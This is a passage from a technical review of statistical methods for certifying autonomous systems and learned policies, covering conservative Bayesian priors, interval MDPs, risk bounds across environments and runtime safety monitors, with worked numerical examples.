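The worst prior is easy to find for a requirement of at most 1 in 10,000 and a record without failures. It puts 75% of its probability at exactly 1 in 100,000, the least favourable value the statement allows, and the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is most likely to pass unnoticed. After n trials without a failure,

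C = 0.75 · (1 − 10⁻⁵)^n / [0.75 · (1 − 10⁻⁵)^n + 0.25 · (1 − 10⁻⁴)^n],

which reaches 0.95 after about 20,500 trials. That is fewer than the uniform prior needs, because the experts' one statement is worth more than a prior that starts out almost certain of failure.

Nobody believes in a prior concentrated on two points. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that as experts specify more of the prior, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

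*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) describes a model checker that applies this idea during a mission. The method uses continuous-time Markov chains, in which each transition has a rate instead of a probability, and treats two kinds of events differently.

For events that have never happened, such as catastrophic damage, the experts give their confidence that the rate lies in each of a few ranges. The estimator then computes the lowest and highest posterior mean over all the priors that fit. For ordinary events, such as a failed cleaning attempt, the experts give a range of guesses λ₀ for the rate and a range of weights t₀, expressed as hours or minutes of imaginary observation. After n events in time t, the posterior mean is

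(t₀λ₀ + n)/(t₀ + t),

and the estimator again takes its lowest and highest values. A model checker for interval models turns both kinds of range into a range for each property.

In the simulated case study, an underwater robot inspects six mooring chains at a wind farm and cleans those that need it. The probability of catastrophic damage must not exceed 5%, the robot must not run out of energy, and within these limits it should clean as many chains as possible. Before each cleaning attempt, it checks every plan for the remaining chains. At the third chain, all eight plans met the limits before the first attempt. Seven met them after that attempt failed, and five after the second failed. The third attempt succeeded.

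The prior for catastrophic damage gave about 88% confidence to a rate below roughly 10⁻⁸ and another 10% to rates up to roughly 10⁻⁷. The upper estimate falls as the robot operates without damage, but by Zhao and colleagues' formula it levels off at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The experts didn't specify how the probability is spread below 10⁻⁸, and it can't be determined from the data.

These ranges of posterior means aren't guaranteed to contain the true rates, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as doing so. If the experts agree on one exact prior, the range shrinks to a single point even though the rate is still uncertain. Suppose the delivery robot's experts expect a success probability between 0.80 and 0.95 and give this guess the weight of ten attempts. The posterior mean then lies between 0.933 and 0.958, above the required 0.9, but the confidence C lies between 0.85 and 0.97. Engineers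 who need to state a confidence therefore need to compute the range of C.

### Missing outcomes and merged ones

Every prior considered so far spreads its probability over the parameters of a given model. If that model has no transition for "robot gets stuck in the lift", the posterior gives that event zero probability, whatever the data. A stuck robot in the log should reveal the error, since no parameter value allows it, but the error may go unnoticed if the logging software records the event as the nearest known outcome, such as a retry.

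One remedy is to add an outcome called "anything else" to every state and count it as a failure. If the delivery robot's model gives this outcome the weight of one imaginary observation, C falls from 0.896 to 0.78. The weight is a judgement, because a log without surprises provides little information about how likely surprises are.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove that sampling alone isn't enough to prove that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1. If the only way to the target is a very rare transition, nobody can produce or check such a proof until that transition appears in the data. The remedy is a known minimum for all nonzero transition probabilities, which engineers have to get from knowledge of the system.

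A model can also merge outcomes that it should keep separate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when there is danger. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind, but a coarser log would show four failures without their types. They extend conservative Bayesian inference to cover uncertainty about the type of each failure, and find that assessors who try to use coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, so it is much safer to record the types.

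### Runs that depend on each other

The posterior treats the 50 finished deliveries as independent. If success and failure come in streaks, perhaps because the corridor is wet on some days, the record contains less information. If the correlation between successive deliveries is 0.5, a standard rule of thumb is that 50 deliveries contain about as much information as 17 independent ones. Scaling the counts down accordingly gives a C of roughly 0.65.

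The dependence can also occur within a run, for example if a robot that has just retried is more likely to crash. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) presents a statistical test of whether the next state depends on more than the present state and action. If it does depend on more, engineers can add the relevant history to the state, for instance by separating first attempts from later ones. This leaves fewer observations for each state, which again makes the choice of prior matter more.

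Passing such a test doesn't prove independence, especially if nothing has failed. Salako and Zhao therefore include this doubt in the prior. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. Tests are independent when λ = x, and failures come in streaks when λ is larger. The assessor states how confident they are that each case holds, and the method again finds the worst prior that fits those statements.

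As tests without failures accumulate, confidence rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. This happens because of the extreme case λ = 1, in which every test repeats the result of the first. In that case, a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999. A better system, with independent tests and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, will eventually fail one, so a very long run without failures is evidence for the first system over the second.

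The assessor with 75% confidence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000 needed about 20,500 trials to reach 95% confidence. If the same assessor allows a 5% chance that test results come in streaks, the conservative confidence never reaches 95%. It peaks at about 90% after about 36,000 trials and falls to 43% after 300,000.

A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), describes two ways to avoid this fall in confidence. If the software is simple enough that it may contain no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. An assessor who is 70% confident that it is fault-free and has a 5% doubt about streaks ends up at about 0.93. The other way is to observe a few failures. A failure followed by a success shows that not every test repeats the last, so confidence can approach 1 again as later tests succeed. A record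 with some failures can therefore support more confidence than a perfect one, although each failure also greatly increases the number of tests needed.

Stopping tests early just to keep confidence near its peak would be a mistake. The fall in confidence is a reason to check whether the tests were too easy or too similar, or whether the test equipment misses failures.

### Probabilities that change

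Suppose both crashes came in the last 25 of the robot's 50 finished deliveries. If its wheels are wearing out, only the recent deliveries describe the robot as it is now, and they give a C of 0.49 instead of 0.896. But even without wear, both crashes would fall in the second half about a quarter of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence of wear.

*Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) looks for such changes by comparing an older and a newer window of runs with a chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. The method reports a change only after several successive tests agree, which prevents some false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

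Bayesian methods calculate the probability of a change directly. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes the standard version, which uses each new observation to update the probability that the process is still unchanged. This version uses priors on the time of the change and on the behaviour before and after it. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies this approach to MDPs, building on methods that track the time since the last change. Zhao and colleagues suggest using change detection to recalibrate their estimators when a rate no longer matches the old data.

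Once engineers detect a change, they can discard the earlier data, but only for the transitions that changed. They can't detect a change that has not yet affected the data, such as a software update that goes out tomorrow.

### Doubting the model itself

Engineers don't have to choose between "the robot has changed" and "it hasn't". They can give each model a prior probability and let the data update it. Suppose they consider a change halfway through the record as likely as no change, with uniform priors for the success probability before and after. The record is about 3.2 times as probable without a change, so the probability of a change falls from 50% to 24%. The overall confidence that the robot now meets its requirement is

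0.76 × 0.896 + 0.24 × 0.49 ≈ 0.80.

Salako and Zhao recommend a cautious way to check any assumption. Engineers replace the model with a slightly more general one that includes the original as a special case, and check how far the conservative confidence drops. If it barely changes, the assumption was harmless, but if it drops a lot, they need evidence for the assumption itself. They can then question the larger model in the same way. Salako and Zhao's own model, for example, can't represent software updates or failures that are more common in some seasons.

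This only covers alternatives that somebody has thought of. To allow for others, the engineers can set aside some probability that the whole model is wrong and assume that the controller fails to meet the property in that case. With 5% set aside, confidence in the delivery robot falls from 0.896 to 0.85, and even a very long record could not raise it above 0.95 unless the record also provided evidence against the unknown alternatives.

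## Can a policy be certified for environments it has not met?

So far, the delivery robot has worked in one building, where each unknown probability has a single true value. Suppose the company wants to sell the robot to customers in buildings where the robot has never worked. Floors, doors and passers-by differ, so the same policy has a different success probability in each building. The company can test the robot in some buildings first, but it learns about each one only from a limited number of deliveries.

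Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, cover both gaps in knowledge with a single guarantee. They assume that the parameters θ of each environment come independently from a distribution ℙ, which can remain unknown. Let J(π, θ) be the performance of policy π in the environment with parameters θ, such as its probability of reaching the goal without a crash. The violation risk of a guaranteed performance J̃ is

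r(π, J̃) = ℙ{θ : J(π, θ) < J̃},

which is the probability that a new environment gives the policy less than J̃. The engineers want a high J̃ and a low upper bound ε on the risk, and they want the statement r ≤ ε to hold at a confidence level such as 99%.

The engineers choose one policy before they know θ. This requirement is harder to meet than the one in the earlier drone study by Badings and colleagues, where the operators could pick a new flight plan each day.

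### Belief about one building and variation among many

A posterior and ℙ are easy to confuse because both are distributions over θ. The posterior describes what the engineers believe about one building, and it narrows as deliveries accumulate. ℙ describes how buildings differ, which more data doesn't change.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 98% of deliveries in half of all buildings and in 86% in the other half. Engineers who pool 50,000 finished deliveries from many buildings will see about 92% successes. If they treat these as observations of one success probability, the posterior will be a narrow peak around 0.92. The satisfaction confidence for a requirement of 0.9 will then be practically 1, even though the robot violates that requirement in half of the buildings.

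The robot's satisfaction confidence of 0.896 means there is a 10.4% probability that it falls short of the requirement in the building where the engineers tested it, not that it would fall short in 10.4% of buildings.

The pooled figure of 0.92 is useful for judging how likely a single delivery in a randomly chosen building is to succeed. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) call this kind of guarantee episodic. They recommend it for one-shot decisions, such as medical ones, where even a single failure is unacceptable. For a robot that will work in the same warehouse for years, they recommend a guarantee on its long-run performance there, which the violation risk measures.

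Episodic guarantees also make poor use of data. A thousand deliveries in one building are all affected by that building's peculiarities, so they aren't independent observations of what happens in a random building. The standard bounds require independent observations, so they can use only one delivery from each building.

A tester can also choose the distribution, as in the work of Chi and colleagues, and the guarantee then holds only for that distribution.

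### From trajectories to a risk bound

The method of Schnitzer and colleagues has five steps:

1. Divide the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train one policy on the training set.
3. In each of the N verification environments, use recorded trajectories to learn an interval MDP that contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − γ. Compute the policy's worst-case performance over its intervals.
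4. Take the lowest of these N figures as the guarantee J̃.
5. Compute the risk bound ε.

The paper trains policies in two ways. The first method learns an interval MDP for each training environment, merges them by taking the lowest lower bound and highest upper bound for every transition, and finds the policy with the best worst-case performance in the merged model. The second uses reinforcement learning to improve performance in the worst training environment. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training intervals, so they can be narrower than a proof would allow. The verification intervals must be sound, and the paper uses Wilson intervals with a correction for small samples.

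Theorem 1 gives the risk bound. For any K up to N, the risk is at most ε with confidence level 1 − η, where ε solves

Σ_i C(N, i) · (1 − γ)^i · γ^(N − i) − (1 − η) = Σ_j C(N, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(N − j),

with i running from K to N and j from 0 to N − K. The first sum is the probability that at least K of the N lower bounds are correct. Subtracting 1 − η leaves the part of the error allowance that is still available for an unlucky sample of environments. The right-hand side is the probability that such a sample contains at most N − K environments from the worst fraction ε.

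### Allowing for a few wrong intervals

With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem gives no bound if all the intervals are required to be correct (K = N). For N = 300 and γ = 0.0001, the probability that all 300 interval MDPs contain the true ones is guaranteed only to be at least 0.9999³⁰⁰ = 0.970. This is below the 99% confidence level, so the left-hand side is negative. Adding more environments would lower this guarantee further.

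Allowing one incorrect interval MDP raises the guaranteed probability to 0.9996, which leaves almost the whole 1% for the sampling of environments. But nobody can tell which interval MDP is wrong, so the risk bound must be calculated as if one of the 300 environments were worse than J̃. The bound is then 0.022. Allowing two incorrect interval MDPs gives 0.028, close to the paper's reported 0.027. Engineers can try every K and keep the best result, because ε doesn't depend on the data.

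A more direct argument, like the earlier one for fully known samples, avoids K altogether. Let t be the performance that a new environment fails to reach with probability ε. The claim r ≤ ε can be wrong only if all N lower bounds are above t. Each lower bound is below t with probability at least ε(1 − γ), since this happens whenever the environment is one of the bad ones and its interval MDP is correct. The probability of a wrong claim is therefore at most (1 − ε(1 − γ))^N, and setting this equal to η gives

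ε = (1 − η^(1/N)) / (1 − γ).

For the same settings, the risk bound is 0.0152, almost exactly the bound for 300 fully known environments. Learning each environment from trajectories therefore adds almost nothing to the risk bound. It does tend to lower J̃, because the worst case over an interval MDP is usually below the policy's true performance.

More trajectories and more environments improve different parts of the guarantee. With only 20 verification buildings, the 99% risk bound can't fall below 0.206, even if the company records a million deliveries in each.

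### Discarding the worst environments

One unusual building can greatly lower J̃. Theorem 2 lets the engineers discard the k worst environments and use the lowest remaining value as J̃, but this raises the risk bound. The first sum in the equation then covers only N − k environments, and K can be at most N − k.

For the drone described below, discarding five of the 300 environments raises the reported risk bound from 0.027 to 0.052, and discarding ten raises it to 0.075. As with the thresholds discussed earlier, the engineers have to choose k, the number of environments to discard, before seeing the figures.

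### Six benchmarks

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems. They generally drew 600 environments for each system, half for training and half for verification, although the Firewire protocol had only 150 for verification. They sampled up to a million trajectories per environment. To measure the true risk, they drew another 1,000 environments and counted how often the policy performed worse than guaranteed.

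| System | Worst sampled environment | Guarantee | Risk bound | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Betting game (coins) | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Firewire protocol (lower is better) | 0.1946 | 0.1967 | 0.055 | 0.004 |
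| Chain (steps, lower is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.027 | 0.002 |

The drone has to reach a target zone without hitting an obstacle, and 15 parameters describe how likely it is to drift at different points along the way. In the worst of the sampled environments, its true success probability was 0.7110. The algorithm, which used only trajectories, guaranteed 0.7100, so not knowing the exact probabilities lowered the guarantee by only 0.001. In three of the 1,000 new environments, the drone's success probability was below 0.7100, so environments worse than the sampled ones do exist.

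The measured risk of 0.003 is about a ninth of the bound because the bound has to hold for 99% of the samples that the engineers might draw, including unlucky ones. The measured risk is close to what an average sample would give. If the engineers knew all 300 environments exactly, a new one would be worse than all of them with probability 1/301, or 0.0033, on average. When Schnitzer and colleagues discarded ten environments, the drone's measured risk was 0.057, much closer to the bound of 0.075.

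A certificate can be valid even if the policy is useless. On the vehicle benchmark, reinforcement learning produced a policy with a success probability of 0.0002 in its worst sampled environment, and the method certified that value. The policy from merged intervals reached 0.7854.

On the chain benchmark, the ranking reversed. One action moves the system forward with probability p and back to the start otherwise, and the other action has these probabilities swapped. The policy from merged intervals always takes the same action in a given state, and it needed 485 steps on average in its worst environment. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that chooses at random. If it chooses each action with probability one half, the system moves forward half the time, whatever p is. On a chain with seven states, that takes 126 steps on average. The trained policy took 127.2, so it had probably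 learned to choose between the actions almost evenly.

A million trajectories in each of 300 verification environments comes to 300 million drone flights. Real weather would change over a million flights, so collecting this much data is realistic only in a simulator.

### Certifying from outcomes alone

The 2026 method of Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues needs far fewer trajectories because it doesn't build a model. It runs the policy many times in each sampled environment and computes a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance directly from the outcomes. For example, if the robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 deliveries in one building, the Clopper–Pearson bound with error probability 0.0001 is about 0.86. The engineers fix a required performance in advance and count the environments whose lower bound reaches it. A theorem much like the one above turns this count into a guarantee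 for the next environment.

On a grid where an agent has to cross one of two slippery bridges, this method gave tighter guarantees than interval MDPs from the same number of environments and runs. The difference grew on a larger grid, because interval MDPs divide the error allowance among more transitions. The method also works for simulated running and walking robots, which move continuously, so their states cannot be listed. In every experiment, the certified level stayed below the level measured in ten million additional runs.

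Building a model still has advantages, because engineers can use one interval MDP to check several requirements, including properties that no finite run can settle. Watching outcomes gives a valid lower bound only if the score can't get worse as a run continues. "Reaches the goal eventually" meets this condition because a run that stops early counts as a failure, but "never crashes" doesn't, since a robot that is safe when the recording stops may crash later.

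The method's proof divides the allowed error by the number of environments plus one. With 200 environments, an error probability of 0.0001 for each, and a confidence level of 99%, the theorem can certify at most about 0.93, even if the policy passes in all 200. For a requirement fixed in advance, the direct argument above gives 0.977 from the same data.

### Why the training samples can't also be the test

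Suppose a training run tries 100 policies, each of which meets the requirement in 70% of buildings. If the policies pass or fail independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one passes in all ten training buildings. The usual bound for ten passes out of ten would then certify, with 90% confidence, that this policy meets the requirement in at least 79% of buildings, although the true share is 70%. The policy would have only a 3% chance of passing in all of ten new buildings.

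*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that a policy's predicted value can be well above its true value even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap. Lin and colleagues train a policy from a fixed record, with no further trials on the real system. They fit ten models to the record, weight each one, and train the policy on steps simulated by models drawn according to these weights. Over 18 standard datasets from simulated robots, their policies averaged 91.2, compared with 88.2 for the best of seven earlier methods. But the returns that the models predicted were consistently higher than the policy's actual performance. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that their method avoids excessive pessimism, and performance did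 keep improving during training. However, the training models' predictions can't serve as a lower bound for a certificate.

Their weights also differ from an ordinary posterior because a model gets more weight if its predictions agree with the critic, a neural network that estimates future reward and changes during training. In one family of tasks, the weights were so uneven that the ten models were equivalent to at most two equally weighted ones. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) deliberately shifts weight towards models in which the policy does badly. Both choices can help training, but the share of models drawn this way in which the policy meets a requirement isn't the satisfaction confidence.

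The result also depends on how long the simulation keeps each model. Lin and colleagues mainly draw a new one at every step. Suppose a robot has to pass ten doors, and the engineers consider it equally likely that its success probability is 0.98 at every door or 0.86 at every door. With a new draw at each door, the robot gets through all ten with probability 0.92¹⁰ = 0.43. If each draw lasts for the whole route, the average probability is 0.52. The second calculation matches what the engineers believe, because the real robot doesn't change between doors. To compute a satisfaction confidence, they need to keep each draw fixed while they check the property.

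After training, engineers can fix the policy, draw new parameters from the ordinary posterior and use them to compute the satisfaction confidence. The result is correct however they chose the policy, provided the model and the prior are right, because the posterior already accounts for all the recorded data. If either is wrong, the new draws contain the same errors as those used in training, and only new observations of the real system can reveal that the policy has exploited them.

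When the samples are real environments, holding some back for verification leaves fewer for training. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) avoids this by training on all of them. Its risk bound depends on the number of support constraints, which are roughly the samples whose removal would change the solution. If only a few of several hundred environments determine the policy, it is unlikely to be tailored to the rest. But this approach requires exact knowledge of each sampled environment.

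### Retraining after a failed test

Engineers usually retrain a controller that fails verification. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) automate this loop in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. Their algorithm trains a neural controller on a set of scenarios and then tests it on newly sampled ones. If the controller violates a safety limit or performs worse than promised, the algorithm adds the failed scenarios to the training set and starts again. The guarantee applies only to the final controller, which must pass on scenarios it never trained on.

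Fresh scenarios remove the bias within each test, but the chance of passing at least one bad controller still grows with repeated attempts, as it does with repeated checks of one robot. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad controller, then after 20 bad controllers there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. The engineers therefore have to divide the allowed error among the attempts.

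### When deployment conditions differ

All these guarantees assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the verification environments. Suppose the drone's guarantee fails on 2.7% of days drawn from ℙ, all of them stormy. If the operators move to a coast where every day is like those days, the guarantee fails every day, even though the theorem is correct.

If no kind of day is more than w times as common in deployment as in testing, the violation risk in deployment is at most w times the risk in testing. For the drone, w = 2 raises the risk bound from 0.027 to 0.054. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies systems whose conditions switch between regimes.

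 The paper proves that a mismatch in how often each regime occurs carries a penalty that no learning method can avoid.

Engineers can reweight their samples if they know how the mix of conditions has changed. Suppose 30 of 300 test days were windy, but half of all deployment days will be. Each windy day then gets nine times the weight of a calm one, and by a standard formula the 300 days are only as informative as 108 equally weighted days. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger samples, and that cutting them off generally biases the estimate.

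*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) covers changes in the disturbances that nobody can specify exactly. It adds a penalty of L · ρ to a bound on the controller's average loss. Here ρ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions. That distance is the smallest average amount by which the training disturbances would have to move to match the deployment distribution. L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the disturbance. Because L depends on the controller, training can look for a controller that is less sensitive to disturbances.

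A similar penalty works for the violation risk if the engineers also lower the guaranteed performance by some margin m. If L now bounds how fast J changes with θ, the risk of falling below J̃ − m is at most ε + Lρ/m. With Lρ = 0.002 and m = 0.05, the drone's guarantee becomes a success probability of at least 0.66, with a risk of at most 0.067 of falling below that. The engineers still have to choose ρ, and they can't determine from simulated trajectories how far the simulator is from reality. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

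Reweighting fails when the same conditions start to have different effects, for example when a worn rotor makes the drone drift more in the same wind. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compared a change in the mix of requests with a change in their correct labels, using a system that sorts users' requests and declines to answer when its confidence is low. When more of the requests were outside the system's scope, its precision fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the requests looked the same but their correct labels had changed, the inputs contained no sign of the problem. Recalibrating on newly labelled data helped with a 5% change but removed about half the answers, and with a 10% change the system stopped answering. For the drone, the equivalent of new labels is a record of flights with the worn rotor.

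## How are neural policies and language-model agents checked this way?

The delivery robot's engineers wrote down its three states by hand. A neural network that steers a robot, or a language-model agent in a long conversation, comes without such a list, so engineers have to build a finite model before they can run a model checker. If they already have an MDP of the environment and can query the policy for its action in any state, they can combine the two. With only records of runs, they have to estimate the controller and its environment together.

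### Asking the policy in every state

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) combines a trained policy with an MDP. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the policy for an action and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear, then passes the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the method doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture.

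One example is an agent on a frozen lake, which moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The Markov chain had 14 states, and the model checker Storm computed a probability of 0.18 that the trained agent falls into the water.

The policy adds no statistical uncertainty to this result, because the tool records exactly what the network does in each state. Only the environment's probabilities can be uncertain. The benchmark fixes the chance of slipping at two thirds, but on a real lake engineers would have to estimate it. They could then draw slipping probabilities from a posterior and check the chain for each draw. They would need to query the network only once per state, because a draw changes the chain's transition probabilities but not which moves are possible.

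Model size is the main obstacle. On a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the MDP has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop. Fixing the policy left a million states but only 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. Building that chain took 52 minutes and checking it took almost four minutes, so checking 10,000 posterior draws one after another would take about 26 days. On a 12 × 12 grid, the check failed. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) says that its medical model is small enough to analyse under every possible policy, but that larger ones won't be.

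*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy. "Memoryless" means that the model chooses its action from the present state alone, so the result doesn't apply to an agent whose next step depends on a whole conversation. If the model picks its answers partly at random, one query per state isn't enough, because engineers need the probability of each action. If they estimate these probabilities from repeated queries, the policy becomes another source of statistical uncertainty.

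### Policies that language models wrote

A November 2026 study, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models write every weight of small policy networks as plain numbers, without training. The language models received the environment's code, the property and a short description. COOL-MC then checked each network. In three environments with up to about 14,600 states, all 18 networks reached the highest probability any policy can achieve.

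The study also compared this probability with a simpler score, the share of states in which a network picks an optimal action. Two taxi networks scored only 39% but completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result.

In a stricter task, the taxi had to complete both jobs without carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. After the language model edited the weights to correct a list of mistakes, the share of states with an optimal action rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored that probability. A score that counts all states equally is a poor guide to whether a policy satisfies a PCTL property, because a single wrong action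 in a state that every run passes through can be enough to violate it.

Even an exact result covers only the property checked. Of six networks written for two jobs, four also completed a third job with probability 1, while the other two completed it with probability 0. The check for two jobs ends at the second delivery, so it couldn't detect this difference.

### Learning the whole chain from recorded runs

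*ProbGuard* does not need a model of the environment. Domain experts choose facts that matter for safety and are either true or false at any moment. For a household agent that must not leave a stove unattended, the facts are that the stove is on, that the agent is in the kitchen, and that the agent has been away too long. Each combination of true and false values is an abstract state, so three facts give at most eight states. ProbGuard turns each recorded run into a sequence of these states and counts the transitions between them.

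It estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where n_ij is the number of recorded moves from i to j, n_i is the number of all moves out of i, and k_i is the number of next states that the experts consider possible. This is the posterior mean under a uniform Dirichlet prior on those next states. ProbGuard uses only this mean, so it doesn't compute a satisfaction confidence. PRISM calculates the probability that the agent stays safe from each state onwards, and the monitor raises an alarm when this falls below a threshold θ.

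The guarantee concerns the difference between the learned chain M̂ and the true chain M. For a safety property ψ,

Pr(|P_M̂(ψ) − P_M(ψ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learned chain's probability of satisfying ψ is within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence.

### How small errors grow

An error in a transition probability can cause a much larger error in the probability that the property holds. The delivery robot reaches its goal with probability a/(a + b), which is 0.96 for a = 0.48 and b = 0.02. If the estimate of a is too low by 0.01 and that of b is too high by 0.01, the result is 0.94. It is off by 0.02, twice the error in each estimate. The factor is 1/(a + b), the average number of attempts before a delivery ends. Now suppose the model has ten time steps per second and the robot stays in the state "driving" with probability 0.999 at each step. Then a + b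 is 0.001, and the same kind of error is multiplied by 1,000.

ProbGuard's proof captures this with a conditioning number, B. An error in the transition probabilities can grow by at most a factor of B, so they have to be accurate to within ε/B. Since halving an error takes four times as much data, the number of visits required to each state is

n_i ≥ (1.1 · B)² · K,

where K is roughly the number of visits needed to estimate a single transition to within ε. A union bound over the states is already included in K.

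For the household agent, B was between 1 and 481, and the paper reports needing between 530 and 100,000 traces. The upper figure looks too low, because with B = 481 the formula requires more than ten million visits to every state. Each of 100,000 traces would have to visit every state more than a hundred times on average.

In a second application, to self-driving cars, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸ because a car has a more than 99.9% probability of staying in the same abstract state from one moment to the next. No realistic amount of data satisfies the formula with B that large. ProbGuard therefore uses raw frequencies for the cars. These come with a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property that the monitor checks and requires 185 to 1,016 traces. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one proportion to within 0.1 at 95% confidence also takes 185 complete runs, so even the learned chain's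 smallest data requirement is the same as that for simply counting safe runs.

Both estimates have trouble with rare events. Suppose the log contains 10,000 visits to a state and no crash. Raw frequencies then give a predicted crash risk of zero. Adding one imaginary crash gives a crash probability of about 1 in 10,000 per step, which at ten steps a second is a predicted risk of almost 10% over 100 seconds.

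The experiments used 30 traces per scenario, which the paper acknowledges is too few for the guarantee. For 30 complete runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.25 at 95% confidence.

### How well the chain predicted violations

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system built from neural networks and hand-written rules, in seven simulated scenarios. The monitor raised an alarm before the violation in all seven. With θ = 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe runs, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, with three of them less than a second before. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

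The household agent was GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, about 41% of its runs became unsafe and 59% completed the task. Both percentages fell when alarms stopped runs. If the monitored runs would have split the same way without alarms, the two drops show how well the alarms separated unsafe runs from successful ones.

| Threshold θ | Unsafe runs stopped in time | Successful runs stopped needlessly |
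|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 82% |

At every threshold, the monitor was more likely to stop an unsafe run than a successful one, but only by 11 to 21 percentage points. The learned chain therefore had some predictive value, though not much. It may have been limited by the small number of traces or by an abstraction that leaves out too much, but we can't determine which from these results.

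They also don't show whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. To check, one would collect all the moments when the chain predicted, say, a 70% probability of staying safe, and count how often the run then stayed safe.

### Estimating the risk of the next action

A reinforcement learning agent that is still learning how its environment works needs a risk estimate before it acts. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies side by side, one for the task and a backup trained only for safety. When the task policy proposes an action, the program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this estimate is below the risk budget for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The step budgets add up to at most ε, the total risk allowed.

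If the environment's probabilities are known, a model checker computes this risk exactly. Otherwise, the program estimates them from the frequencies the agent has seen so far and calculates the risk over the next H steps. If every estimated distribution over next states is within ε′/H of the true one in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of next states), the H-step risk is off by at most ε′. The time limit thus keeps errors from growing by more than a factor of H, whereas ProbGuard's conditioning number can be in the millions. However, the limit requires Goodall and Belardinelli to assume that any action that is too risky in the long run can be identified as such within H steps.

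Their guarantee requires the agent to have tried each action in each state on the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and a total allowed risk of 5%, which leaves 0.0005 per step. With 100 states, H = 10 and ε′ = 0.00025, the agent would need more than 10¹¹ tries of every action in every state, leaving aside constant factors. These include the dangerous actions, so in an unknown environment the guarantee begins only after the agent has done many of the things that the shield is meant to prevent.

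The budgets also don't seem to guarantee the theorem's bound. The theorem limits the total risk to ε if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε. But the budgets cover only the task policy's actions. If the backup policy takes the first step at a risk of almost 5% and the task policy then uses up the remaining budgets, the total can approach 10%.

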